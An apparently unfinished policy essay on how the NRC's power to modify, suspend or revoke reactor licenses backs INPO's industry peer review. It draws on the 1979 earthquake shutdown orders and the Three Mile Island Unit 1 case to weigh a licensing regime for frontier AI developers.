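# The reactor operating license as the sanction behind nuclear industry self-regulation, and the case for licensing frontier AI

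## What an operating license is, and who oversees a reactor

An operating license is the permission a nuclear power reactor in the United States needs to run. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, grants it to a utility, the electricity company that runs the plant. The NRC can later change the license's terms (modification), stop its use for a time (suspension) or end it (revocation).

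The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body, also examines every American nuclear plant. The utilities founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and they pay for it. INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff, some on loan from other utilities, to look for weaknesses in how a plant operates. This is peer review, in which people from an industry evaluate the safety practice of a company in that industry. INPO cannot fine a utility or close a reactor, but utilities respond to its findings with plans to correct the problems, and chief executives take a bad grade seriously.

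A common explanation for why utilities follow INPO's advice is that the NRC's power backs it. Judging that explanation requires knowing what each body does and what a utility could lose.

### The license and what it is worth

The NRC draws its authority mainly from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A utility's binding duties come from statutes, NRC regulations and orders, and the license itself, which includes detailed technical specifications. NRC inspectors check whether the plant complies. The agency also sorts reactors into five performance categories. Reactors in the third and fourth categories get additional oversight, and a reactor in the fifth has to shut down. In its 2026 assessments, the NRC placed no reactor in the third, fourth, or fifth category, so a forced shutdown is unlikely for most plants in most years.

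Shutting down a reactor is also very expensive. An idle reactor earns nothing, but most of its costs continue. The owner must still service the debt, pay the guards, operators and maintenance crews, and cool the fuel, which gives off heat even after the reaction stops. Stopping saves some fuel, but fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. A utility that has promised power to its customers must also buy the missing electricity from someone else at that day's market price.

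A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours in a full day. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, closing it loses $960,000 in sales a day, or about $350 million a year, not counting repairs. In E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Jeff Place, an INPO executive, put the cost of recovering from even a very simple scram (an emergency shutdown) at roughly $10 million.

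These sums give a utility good reason to fear the NRC. They also give it a reason to listen to INPO apart from the license, since a plant that breaks down less often earns more. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 percent of its possible output and had six automatic shutdowns (scrams) a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 percent and most plants had no automatic scrams. The figures are INPO's own and do not isolate what INPO contributed. Still, utilities may follow INPO's advice simply because it is profitable.

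### What INPO is

INPO wrote a chapter about itself in January 2025 for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the NRC published in May 2026. Because INPO is describing itself, the chapter is more reliable on what INPO does than on how well it works. INPO had 22 members at the time, and every organization with a license to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had belonged continuously. Members' dues, which are based on each member's number of sites and reactors, supply most of a budget of about $110 million. The staff of about 375 includes employees on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

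The chief executives of the utilities sit on INPO's board. Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that they expect INPO "to be demanding of their performance". But the companies under review pay INPO, a weakness that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has pointed out.

INPO and the NRC also apply different standards. NRC inspectors check whether a plant meets federal requirements. INPO's evaluators assess how far it falls short of excellence, using criteria that INPO writes with the industry and that often go beyond the law. A plant can therefore comply with its license and still receive a long list of criticisms from INPO.

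### A plant evaluation, step by step

The fullest outside description of INPO's inspections comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and reported in January 2011. At the time, an inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from utilities, and the rest were peers who joined for that one visit. Each inspection took five to six weeks, and plants were inspected every two years.

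The team spent two weeks studying data the site had sent ahead, then two weeks at the plant. Evaluators watched maintenance and engineering work, examined radiation protection, chemistry and training, and put operating crews through exercises in a control-room simulator. Where the timing allowed, they also watched the reactor start up or shut down. They paid much of their attention to matters that cross departments, such as whether managers tolerate known faults. The team then spent a week on internal review and writing, and perhaps another week going over the results with INPO's president.

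When the team finds a large enough gap between practice and the standard, it writes an "area for improvement", a formal record of the gap and its causes. The utility replies with the corrections it commits to make, and INPO includes the reply in the final report. The next visiting team checks whether the corrections worked.

The utility's chief executive hears the results in person at a closed exit meeting. Besides the formal findings, the team often shares impressions it could not document, hoping the utility will deal with a problem before it shows up in the plant's performance. The chief executive also learns the plant's overall rating. INPO began assessing overall performance in 1983 and eventually turned the assessment into a number from 1 (excellent) to 5. It defines a 5 as performance at which "the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced".

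Few plants get poor ratings. According to the oil spill commission, about 40 percent of sites were rated 1, another 40 to 50 percent were rated 2, and 10 to 15 percent were rated 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

INPO has since changed the routine. Full reviews now take place under the name of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, INPO's international counterpart, with teams of roughly 18 to 25. Midway between full reviews, INPO makes a shorter visit with a core team of four, adding people if the plant is performing poorly. Like the full review, the shorter visit ends with a rating from 1 to 5 and an exit meeting with the chief executive. Together, the two programs bring evaluators to a plant about every two years, and INPO's staff follow each plant's data continuously between visits.

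### What INPO can do to a utility that resists

INPO keeps its ratings from the public, but at an annual conference its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals the grade of every site. According to the oil spill commission, an executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, in front of everyone, INPO names only the plants with a 1.

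The owners of nuclear plants insure their property through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer has access to INPO's ratings and charges less for plants with good ones. It also requires a utility that leaves INPO to show how it will replace INPO's oversight, though no utility had left when the commission wrote.

If a member still does not respond, INPO can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and finally suspend its membership. In 2007 INPO wrote that it had never needed to suspend a member, and that suspension would limit a utility's ability to obtain insurance.

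The accounts are less clear about closure. The commission described a grade of 5 as "triggering a shutdown" without explaining who would order it. INPO has no authority to do so, so either the utility would have to stop the reactor itself or the NRC would have to step in. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, which covered testimony by INPO's leaders in August 2010, INPO persuaded some companies during its first 15 years to shut plants, or to delay starting them, until they had resolved particular safety problems. The dispute is over what those companies thought would happen if they refused.

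INPO also shares some of its findings with the NRC. If it learns that a utility has failed to comply with federal rules, it tells the utility, and it makes sure the NRC finds out if the utility doesn't report the failure. The commission went further and wrote that INPO notifies the NRC when it has found serious problems at specific plants. A utility that ignores INPO may therefore have to explain the same problem to the agency that licenses it.

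### The thesis in two versions

A backstop is a government sanction that applies if self-regulation fails. The strong version of the thesis is that peer review works because the NRC can take the license away. On this view, if Congress removed the NRC's power to stop a reactor but left INPO, the insurer and the annual conference as they are, utilities would soon stop correcting findings that are expensive to fix.

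In the weaker version, the license is one pressure among several. Without it, INPO would lose some influence, probably more at the worst-run plants than elsewhere, but most utilities would keep fixing most of the problems its teams found.

William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, leaned toward the strong version. In Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010), he said he wanted an INPO-like body for offshore drilling, "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority". His commission cited cautionary cases from other industries. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program, which the agency's chairman ended as a failure in 2008. Electric utilities managed their toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released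 more than a billion gallons of it. Both cases are evidence against self-policing without outside enforcement. They are weaker evidence about the license in particular, because neither program, as the commission described it, had anything like INPO's visiting teams or its link to an insurer.

INPO's leaders tend to explain its influence without mentioning the license. James Ellis, a retired admiral who had run INPO, gave five reasons for its success in a Stanford talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015): the engagement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on nuclear safety, industry support, accountability and independence. Under accountability he listed grades, industry pressure and insurance rates. A Hoover Institution summary of a seminar with Ellis gives much the same five reasons. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth study of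 the industry's transformation, also emphasizes communal pressure, which, as the title suggests, exists because an accident at any one plant endangers every owner. I would not read too much into the license's absence from Ellis's list, because he was explaining what INPO does well, and a constant threat to every plant is easy to leave out of such an explanation.

That constancy also makes the thesis hard to test. Every commercial power reactor in the country has needed a license and every license holder has belonged to INPO, so there is no ordinary comparison group of American plants with peer review but no license threat, and any test has to rely on less direct evidence.

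One test case is a utility that refuses to improve. If peers and insurers get it to improve without the NRC's involvement, that supports the weaker version. If years of INPO warnings achieve little until the NRC shuts down the reactor, as happened at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, that supports the strong version. The support is limited, because such a case shows that the license was needed for one stubborn company but doesn't explain why the others complied.

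Changes at the NRC are another way to test the two versions. If the strong version is right, utilities should take INPO less seriously when the NRC becomes reluctant to close plants, and more seriously when it has just closed one. Under the weaker version, the change should be smaller or limited to poor performers.

It would also help to know how utilities respond to INPO findings that no federal rule covers. The NRC does not withdraw a license because a plant falls short of excellence, so if plants at little risk of NRC action still made costly corrections in response to these findings, that would be hard to explain under the strong version. Its defenders could reply that a poor INPO rating attracts the NRC's attention, but then compliance should depend on how much the NRC finds out.

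The chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which began in 1985, offers a suggestive comparison from outside the reactor licensing system. Its American trade association can expel firms that do not comply, but research that the oil spill commission cited credited pressure from other executives more than the formal sanction of expulsion. Reactors that run under some permission other than an NRC license would be a closer comparison, if INPO reviewed them.

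The question now matters for artificial intelligence because advocates of peer review among AI companies look to INPO as a precedent. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, need no operating license in the United States. If the strong version is right, a copy of INPO for these companies would therefore lack what made the original work.

A government could supply a backstop through a licensing regime, under which nobody may carry on an activity until they satisfy a public authority and receive its permission, which the authority can later withdraw. Or it could rely on stop power alone, the legal authority to halt an activity that needed no prior permission. A company could then proceed until officials noticed a problem and decided to act.

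## 1954 to 1979: the legal power to change, suspend or revoke a license

Until 1954 the federal government had a monopoly on nuclear reactors. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* opened the business to private companies, on condition that each reactor had a license from the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in 1975, so "the Commission" in the Act now means the NRC. Its powers over existing licenses come mostly from sections 186 to 189 of the Act (42 U.S.C. §§ 2236–2239). Apart from numbering and cross-references, Congress has left sections 186 to 188 as it wrote them in 1954.

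### What the Act allows

Under section 186, the Commission may revoke a license on any of four grounds:

- The applicant made a material false statement in the application or in another statement of fact that the Act requires.
- The application, an inspection, a report or some other source reveals conditions that would justify refusing the license if the company were applying for the first time.
- The company fails to build or run the plant according to its permit, its license or its technical specifications.
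- The company violates the Act or one of the Commission's regulations.

A utility can therefore lose its license without breaking any rule, if something newly discovered about the plant would have justified refusing the license at the start. The NRC licenses a reactor only if it has reasonable assurance of adequate protection for the public, and under section 186 the plant must keep meeting that test. The Act does not quantify "reasonable" or "adequate", so much depends on the judgment of whoever holds office. The Commission is also never obliged to revoke a license, however serious the violation.

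Under section 187, the terms of every license can change when Congress amends the Act or the Commission issues new rules. The owner of a plant licensed in 1970 cannot insist on the 1970 rules, although the NRC's own regulations require its staff to justify most new demands on existing plants. Suspension has no section of its own, but section 189 lists it among the proceedings that carry a right to a hearing, and the NRC also relies on its general power under section 161 to issue safety orders.

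Congress provided for the possibility that revoking a license would leave a reactor full of fuel and a region short of electricity. After a revocation, the Commission may immediately retake the plant's "special nuclear material", the Act's term for plutonium and enriched uranium. The government owned all such material in 1954, so "retake" was literally accurate. In cases of extreme importance to national defense or public health and safety, the Commission may take the fuel, or enter the plant and run it, before going through the usual administrative procedures.

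Section 188 allows the Commission to order a takeover of a plant that the public still needs after its owner has lost the license. The Commission must first consult the state or federal agency that regulates the utility. It may then keep the plant running for as long as necessary, or until a new license takes effect. The government must pay just compensation for using the plant.

These provisions make revocation a more credible threat on paper, because a utility cannot assume that its customers' need for power will protect its license. But the NRC has no reserve of reactor operators, so it would presumably have to rely on the plant's existing crews or another utility to run the reactor.

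### Notice, hearings and orders that take effect at once

Ordinarily, the Commission must warn a utility before beginning proceedings to withdraw, suspend or revoke its license. Section 186 requires the Commission to follow section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which applies to federal agencies in general. Under that rule, the agency must tell the license holder in writing what facts or conduct might justify the action, and give it a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. A utility that fixes the problem in time can keep its license. The NRC's regulations for radioactive-materials licenses repeat the rule almost word for word and extend it to license modifications.

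The agency may skip the warning if the license holder acted willfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it to move faster. This exception is wide for a safety regulator, since most good reasons for closing a reactor are safety reasons.

Section 189 requires the Commission to hold a hearing when it proposes to suspend, revoke or amend a license, but only if someone whose interest may be affected asks for one. Those entitled to ask can include people who live near the plant as well as the utility.

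The NRC's regulation on orders, section 2.202 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 2.202), allows an order to take effect before a hearing in urgent cases. An order must describe the violation or hazard, set a deadline for the utility's answer, and explain the right to a hearing. The NRC may make the order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the violation was willful, and gives its reasons. The utility must then obey the order while contesting it.

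Under the current rule, the utility can ask the presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect on the ground that the NRC lacked adequate evidence. Even if the officer agrees, the order stays in force until the commissioners have considered it.

The timing matters because even a utility that wins its hearing can lose sales while it waits. A three-month wait would cost about $86 million in sales, at the $960,000 a day estimated earlier for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. That gives the utility a strong reason to satisfy the NRC's staff before they write an order.

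### From a notice of violation to revocation

Most enforcement stops well short of closing a reactor. The NRC can choose among these measures, listed roughly from mildest to most severe:

| Measure | What it does | Is it binding? | Who issues it | How a utility can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of violation | Describes a breach and asks what the utility will do about it | The utility must reply | Regional or headquarters staff | Deny the violation in its reply |
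| Civil penalty | Fines the utility | Yes, once the NRC imposes it by order | Senior staff | Protest in writing, then ask for a hearing |
| Demand for information under 10 CFR 50.54(f) | Requires sworn answers that help the NRC decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the license | Yes | Senior staff or the commissioners | Object in its answer; there is no right to a hearing |
| Confirmatory action letter | Records what the utility has agreed to do, often including staying shut | No | Usually the head of an NRC regional office | Refuse to agree, and risk an order |
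| Order modifying, suspending or revoking the license | Changes the license's terms, stops its use or ends it | Yes | Senior staff or the commissioners | Answer, ask for a hearing, appeal to the commissioners, then go to a federal appeals court |

A confirmatory action letter has less legal force than a fine but can be more severe, because a utility that agrees in one to stay shut for two months loses far more than it would by paying most fines. Utilities agree to such letters partly because the NRC could order the same thing. The NRC can also put requirements into a confirmatory order, which, unlike the letter, binds the utility. It issued one for the Maine Yankee plant after the Three Mile Island accident (NRC, *Confirmatory Order*).

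The NRC does not have to work through its sanctions in order of severity. In September 1979 Consumers Power, the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan, found two valves locked open in a pipe leading out of the containment, the structure that should hold in radioactive material after an accident. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (1980), the valves may have been open since April 1978, and the plant had run for most of that time. Nobody was harmed, but with the valves open, an accident that damaged the fuel could have released a large amount of radioactivity, and no instrument would have identified them as the source of the leak.

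On November 9 the NRC's staff proposed $450,000 in civil penalties against Consumers Power and ordered the company to review its checklists and procedures, inspect its safety equipment every month, and meet NRC managers before restarting. A week later the agency's enforcement director wrote to the chief executives of every utility with a reactor license or construction permit. He told them what had happened to Consumers Power and said he intended to do the same wherever ineffective management led to a serious breach of safety.

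The $450,000 fine would be roughly $2 million in today's money, or about two days' sales for the 1,000-megawatt reactor in the earlier estimate. The fine alone would not have worried a large utility for long. The requirement to meet the NRC before restarting could have cost it more.

The NRC combined measures again on December 5, 1979, after Unit 1 of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania ran for about two hours outside its license limits. It sent the owner, Duquesne Light, a notice of violation, an order modifying the license and proposed civil penalties.

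### The earthquake orders of March 1979

The NRC had already used orders to restrict how reactors ran. In 1977 corrosion was denting tubes in the steam generators of Surry 2, a reactor in Virginia. In August the NRC let the reactor run only until September 15, when the utility had to inspect the tubes. In October it allowed another six months of operation. In April 1978 the NRC modified Beaver Valley 1's license because of an error in the analysis of its emergency cooling system.

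In March 1979 the agency went much further and issued simultaneous shutdown orders for five of the 70 reactors with operating licenses. They were Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and both units at Surry.

The trouble came from a computer program that Stone and Webster, the engineering firm behind all five plants, had used to calculate how much an earthquake would strain the pipes. An earthquake shakes a pipe sideways and up and down, and each motion can push the pipe in either direction. The program calculated the two loads separately and then added them with their signs, so loads in opposite directions partly canceled.

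Suppose one motion produces a load of 10 units and the other a load of −8. The program would have added them to get 2, even though it did not track when each load peaked and the two might not have cancelled. Adding the sizes regardless of sign gives 18. Taking the square root of the sum of the squares, another accepted method, gives about 12.8. An engineer relying on the program could have made the pipe supports much too weak.

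The NRC (1979) described the sequence in a notice that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent to a Virginia congressman. In October 1978 Duquesne Light told the agency about a related design error at Beaver Valley. By then a newer program had predicted much higher stresses than the old one, but nobody explained the difference until a meeting on March 8, 1979. The next day the NRC learned that the error affected the other four reactors. Its engineers spent the weekend reviewing the recalculations in Stone and Webster's Boston offices, and by March 12 the incomplete results showed high stresses in several important safety systems.

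They worried most that a single earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. The shaking could break a pipe, draining cooling water from the reactor, and also knock out the emergency systems meant to replace that water.

Harold Denton, the NRC official in charge of reactor regulation, signed the orders on March 13. The NRC gave the owner of Surry 1 two days to bring the reactor to cold shutdown and 20 days to answer or ask for a hearing. The owner had to "show cause", or explain why it should not have to redo the calculations, strengthen any weak pipes, and keep the reactor shut until it had finished. The order took effect immediately, so the reactor had to close before the owner's explanation was due.

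The orders that week forced at most three running reactors to stop, so "closed five reactors" is a slight overstatement. Surry 2 was already down for steam generator repairs, and Duquesne Light had stopped Beaver Valley 1 on March 9. The orders meant that the owners of those two reactors could no longer decide for themselves when to restart them.

The orders lasted far longer than the time the NRC gave the plants to close. The dates below come from the NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* and, for Surry 2, from the NRC's *Order* lifting the suspension:

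| Reactor | Shutdown order ended | Time in force |
|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | May 24, 1979 | 72 days |
| FitzPatrick | August 14, 1979 | 154 days |
| Beaver Valley 1 | August 1979 | About five months |
| Surry 1 | August 22, 1979 | 162 days |
| Surry 2 | March 26, 1980 | 379 days |

Surry 2 would have been out of service for much of that year anyway. For the other plants, an early "best case" schedule from the NRC projected restarts between the end of April and early June. Maine Yankee restarted about a month after its projected date, and the others more than two months after theirs. Maine Yankee's owner repeatedly sent the agency new calculations through April and May and, according to the NRC, asked Denton to lift or change the order. He lifted it six days after the last submission.

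The new calculations revealed some weaknesses, though fewer than the scale of the closures might suggest. At Surry 2 the owner reanalyzed 62 sets of piping. Seventeen needed hardware changes, seven of them because of excessive earthquake stress. Others needed work because the pipes as built did not match the drawings, or for reasons that had little to do with the program's error. At Maine Yankee the NRC first thought the problem was extensive, then found that it affected 19 lines.

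Waiting a few months to close the plants would probably have been harmless, but the NRC imposed a certain and heavy cost on the owners to avoid a small chance of a very bad accident. Denton testified on March 27 that the chance of an earthquake stronger than a plant's design allowed for was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year at each site, or about 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 24,000 over a five-month shutdown. The NRC warned that such estimates could be off by more than a factor of ten. Some pipes also appeared too weak for smaller earthquakes, which Denton thought were roughly five times as likely.

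By October 1979 the NRC had found similar errors at about 20 other operating reactors, but it did not order any of them to shut down over it. Most had used the faulty method on only a few systems and kept running. At Brunswick in North Carolina, where the problem was extensive, the utility closed the plant voluntarily. At Salem 1 in New Jersey, the NRC used an "Immediate Action Letter", which seems to have worked much as a confirmatory action letter does now. Some utilities were evidently willing to stop without an order, but they had just seen what the NRC could do if they refused.

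These cases are good evidence that the NRC could close plants quickly, on incomplete calculations, and keep them closed for months. They are much weaker evidence of how a threat to the license affects badly run plants, because the engineering firm's program was at fault, the owners had a technical problem with a technical solution, and INPO did not yet exist.

The NRC was more patient after the Three Mile Island accident on March 28, letting some other reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, keep running while their owners made changes. When Senator Gary Hart asked why, the NRC answered that the Three Mile Island accident, unlike the one it feared from an earthquake, had required several actions in a particular sequence, and that a repeat within weeks was unlikely. After a further review, the remaining Babcock & Wilcox plants shut down temporarily for more changes.

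Critics say the NRC has long used its discretion inconsistently. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019) contrasts the plants that the agency closed over weak earthquake protection, including Beaver Valley, Maine Yankee and Surry, with Diablo Canyon in California. The NRC let Diablo Canyon's two reactors keep running although, in the group's view, their owner had not resolved a similar problem. The NRC maintained that the plant could withstand the earthquakes in question. If the group is right, how much a utility fears closure should depend partly on how it expects the agency to treat it.

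### Petitions from outsiders

Under 10 CFR 2.206, anyone may petition the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke a license, but must give the facts that justify the request. A senior official then either begins a proceeding or explains in writing why not. The commissioners may choose to review a refusal, but the petitioner has no right to appeal to them, and federal courts have generally declined to review the agency's decisions not to act. A plant's neighbor therefore cannot force the NRC to issue an order, although they can ask for a hearing on one it has already issued.

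On March 29, 1979, the day after the Three Mile Island accident, the Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power petitioned the NRC to suspend the license of every pressurized water reactor, the most common type in the country. Almost eight months later, on November 23, the NRC acknowledged the petition in *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)* (1979) and promised a decision within a reasonable time.

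Petitioners wanted the Maine Yankee plant to stay shut after its owner had corrected the earthquake calculations. They were concerned about evacuation plans and another unfinished safety analysis, and they argued that a continued shutdown would give the owner an incentive to finish the analysis. But the NRC would authorize a restart once the owner had resolved the problem behind the order, unless another concern was serious enough by itself to justify closing the plant.

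That limits how far INPO can rely on the NRC's power. If the NRC applies the same reasoning elsewhere, it will not keep a reactor shut merely to make its owner speed up unrelated improvements, including those INPO recommends that go beyond federal rules.

### Has the NRC ever revoked a reactor's license?

It is unsettled whether the NRC or its predecessor has ever revoked a power reactor's operating license for cause. "For cause" excludes routine terminations, which an owner requests from the NRC after retiring a plant and cleaning up the site. Neither the 1979 orders described above nor the Peach Bottom order of 1987 revoked a license.

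The NRC's public lists of enforcement actions do not by themselves show whether a power reactor's license was ever revoked. *Issued Significant Enforcement Actions* and *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* both put orders to modify, suspend and revoke in one group, so a heading that includes "revoking" does not prove that a revocation took place. The second list also mixes power reactors with research reactors, and it begins only in 1996, so it would not include a revocation from the 1960s or 1970s.

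The NRC has reasons to prefer suspension to revocation. An operating license also covers possession of the reactor and its fuel, which someone has to guard and cool whether or not the plant ever runs again. Revocation would force the NRC to find another legal arrangement for that work, perhaps with an owner that had just lost its main source of income. Suspension keeps the company responsible for the work and gives it a reason to spend money on repairs, because it can earn the right to restart the plant.

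## 1979 to 1986: Three Mile Island and the start of industry peer review

On March 28, 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open, and about half of its fuel melted. The plant's other reactor, Unit 1, was undamaged. Its operator, Metropolitan Edison, had shut it down in February for refueling, and it did not run again until October 1985. The NRC never revoked the license for Unit 1, but the company could not use it for six years.

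### The order that kept Unit 1 shut

On July 2, 1979, the NRC ordered Metropolitan Edison, effective immediately, to keep Unit 1 shut until further notice and promised a hearing before any restart. The NRC's *Order and Notice of Hearing* (1979), dated August 9, explained why the agency lacked "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely.

Babcock & Wilcox had designed both units. Its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, hold relatively little water, so the reactor is unusually sensitive to a fault in the water supply, and the operators have to respond correctly under stress.

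That weakness alone had not kept other Babcock & Wilcox plants shut. Unit 1 also stood next to a wrecked, radioactive reactor whose cleanup might interfere with it, and the emergency plans had known faults. The NRC also doubted that Metropolitan Edison had the managers, technical staff and money to run one reactor while cleaning up another.

The NRC staff recommended eight sets of actions before a restart. These included retraining and re-examining every operator, holding an emergency exercise, and separating Unit 1's ventilation and radioactive waste systems from Unit 2's. The company also had to "demonstrate" its managerial capability. It could not do this by calculation, whereas Stone and Webster's engineers could satisfy the earthquake orders of March 1979 with better calculations and stronger pipe supports.

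### Six years of hearings

A three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, which acts as the NRC's trial court, heard the case near the plant. The hearings took more than 155 days and involved thirteen parties, including the state of Pennsylvania, the Union of Concerned Scientists and local residents.

In August 1981 the board approved the company's management, subject to ten new license conditions, and in December it approved the equipment and emergency plans once the company had corrected various deficiencies. But shortly before the August decision, the NRC's staff had told the board that two senior operators might have cheated on their licensing exams. The board reopened the hearing and decided in the company's favor again in July 1982.

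Harold Hartman, a former operator at Unit 2, made a worse allegation. He said staff there had falsified measurements of leaking cooling water before the accident. Federal prosecutors indicted Metropolitan Edison, and the case ended in a plea agreement and a conviction. In April 1983, with several such matters unresolved, the NRC's staff began to re-examine its earlier conclusion that the company's managers had enough integrity to run a reactor. The NRC's staff reaffirmed that conclusion in July 1984.

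By January 1985, the NRC's staff had said that the company had made virtually all of the equipment changes recommended in 1979. But at a meeting that month, the five commissioners could not agree on whether to hold more hearings about management, according to press reports collected in *Island Update* (1985), published by TMI Alert, a local group opposed to the restart.

The commissioners decided in February against more hearings, and on May 29 they voted 4 to 1 to lift the shutdown order. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985) explains that the law requires the agency to lift an immediately effective order once the concerns behind it are adequately resolved. Most of the misconduct had taken place before the accident, at Unit 2, and the NRC found that the people involved either no longer ran Unit 1 or had been cleared by investigators. It therefore had no legal ground to keep the reactor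 shut as punishment.

James Asselstine, the dissenting commissioner, wrote that the company had "failed to demonstrate that it is fit to hold an NRC license". Another commissioner, Frederick Bernthal, voted for the restart but wrote that in a competitive market "such grievous mistakes would cost you the store". He also found it strange that the same management ran another reactor, Oyster Creek in New Jersey, and that no commissioner had ever seriously tried to close it.

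The Oyster Creek comparison complicates the idea that utilities feared for their licenses because the NRC was watching how well they managed their plants. If doubts about the company's managers justified closing a reactor in Pennsylvania, they should also have raised the question of closing Oyster Creek in New Jersey. Bernthal suspected that the doubts had little basis in fact. Another possible explanation is that the NRC acted on bad management mainly where an accident had drawn attention to it. If so, a poorly run utility that had avoided a serious accident had less to fear.

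### Neighbors and courts

The NRC was not the only body that kept Unit 1 shut. People Against Nuclear Energy, an association of Harrisburg-area residents, argued that a restart would cause severe psychological harm and damage nearby communities. The NRC refused to take evidence on these claims, according to the Supreme Court opinion in the case, as published by FindLaw.

In January 1982 a federal appeals court in Washington barred the NRC from authorizing a restart until it had complied with the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. The court later lifted the injunction because operating problems were keeping the reactor shut anyway. The Supreme Court ruled for the NRC in April 1983. The Act did not require the agency to consider the residents' possible psychological harm, according to the Environmental Law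 Reporter's summary of the ruling, *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983).

The NRC's 1985 vote to allow the restart led to another lawsuit. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Three Mile Island Alert appealed within minutes. The appeals court in Philadelphia kept the plant closed while it considered the case, which it decided on August 27. The Los Angeles Times' *Power Plant Restart OKd* reported that the court later voted 10 to 2 against rehearing the case, leaving the company free to restart the reactor the following week unless the Supreme Court intervened. The reactor started up in early October, about four months after the NRC's vote.

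So a shutdown order exposed a utility to opponents, who could prolong the hearing, and to the courts, which could review the restart decision, as well as to the NRC's judgment. The NRC admitted that the process had taken considerably longer than it expected.

### What the shutdown cost

Unit 1 could produce about 800 megawatts of electricity, worth $768,000 a day at the $40 per megawatt-hour assumed earlier. The order of July 1979 and the vote of May 1985 were 2,158 days apart. Running at full power throughout, the reactor would have produced about $1.7 billion worth of electricity in that time. At 63 percent of possible output, which was typical of American plants in the early 1980s, it would have produced about $1 billion worth.

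The order caused only part of that loss. Corrosion had damaged the tubes in Unit 1's steam generators, and the company needed a license amendment before it could run the reactor with repaired tubes. The licensing board did not authorize the amendment until 1984. As with Surry 2 in 1979, the reactor would have been idle for part of the time even without the order.

The shareholders did not necessarily bear the whole cost either. The company had to buy replacement power, and state regulators decided how much of that cost it could pass on to its customers. In June 1979 and again in May 1980, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission ruled on how to divide the financial burden of the accident. The NRC, answering a letter about the cost to customers, said that electricity rates were a matter for state commissions and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Some officials wanted power companies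 across the country to share the cost of the cleanup and the replacement power, but they did not succeed.

GPU Nuclear, a new subsidiary of the same parent, took over the license in January 1982, while Unit 1 was still shut down. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the company had replaced many of its officers. The shutdown probably contributed to these changes, since the company could not restart Unit 1 without satisfying the NRC about its management. But the company also faced a criminal case and had to clean up the ruined Unit 2 reactor, and either might have forced out the old managers.

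### What the Kemeny Commission asked for

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a 12-member commission to investigate it, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported in October 1979. The NRC's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989) reprinted each recommendation with an account of its outcome.

The Kemeny Commission wanted both a stronger government regulator and stronger self-regulation. It warned that meeting government requirements "does not guarantee safety" and concluded that the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence". It suggested that the recently created INPO, or something similar, could set those standards and carry out independent evaluations.

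The Kemeny Commission asked the government to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, increase penalties, and regularly review every plant's performance in public. It wanted the agency to adopt criteria for revoking licenses, for imposing lesser sanctions such as probation, and for deciding which violations should close a plant immediately. It also thought a company should have to show it could manage a plant competently to qualify for an operating license.

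The NRC kept its five commissioners but became more willing to fine utilities. In 1979 the law limited penalties to $5,000 a day for each violation and $25,000 for all violations within 30 days. The NRC probably used this limit to set the $450,000 fine it proposed for the open valves at Palisades, since the sum equals the maximum for 18 months. Congress later raised the limit to $100,000 a day for each violation and removed the 30-day maximum. The NRC issued four penalties to reactor owners in 1977, totaling $58,000, and 52 in 1987, totaling $3,585,500.

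The average penalty in 1987 was still only about $69,000, or roughly $200,000 in today's money. A 1,000-megawatt reactor sells that much electricity in about five hours.

The NRC never adopted the separate revocation criteria the Kemeny Commission wanted. In 1989 it said its enforcement policy was enough and that it chose sanctions according to the conditions at each plant. Utilities therefore had no clear rule about what would lead the NRC to revoke a license. A cautious utility might have avoided anything that could put its license at risk, while one that had never seen the NRC revoke a license might have concluded that it never would.

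### Why utility executives founded INPO

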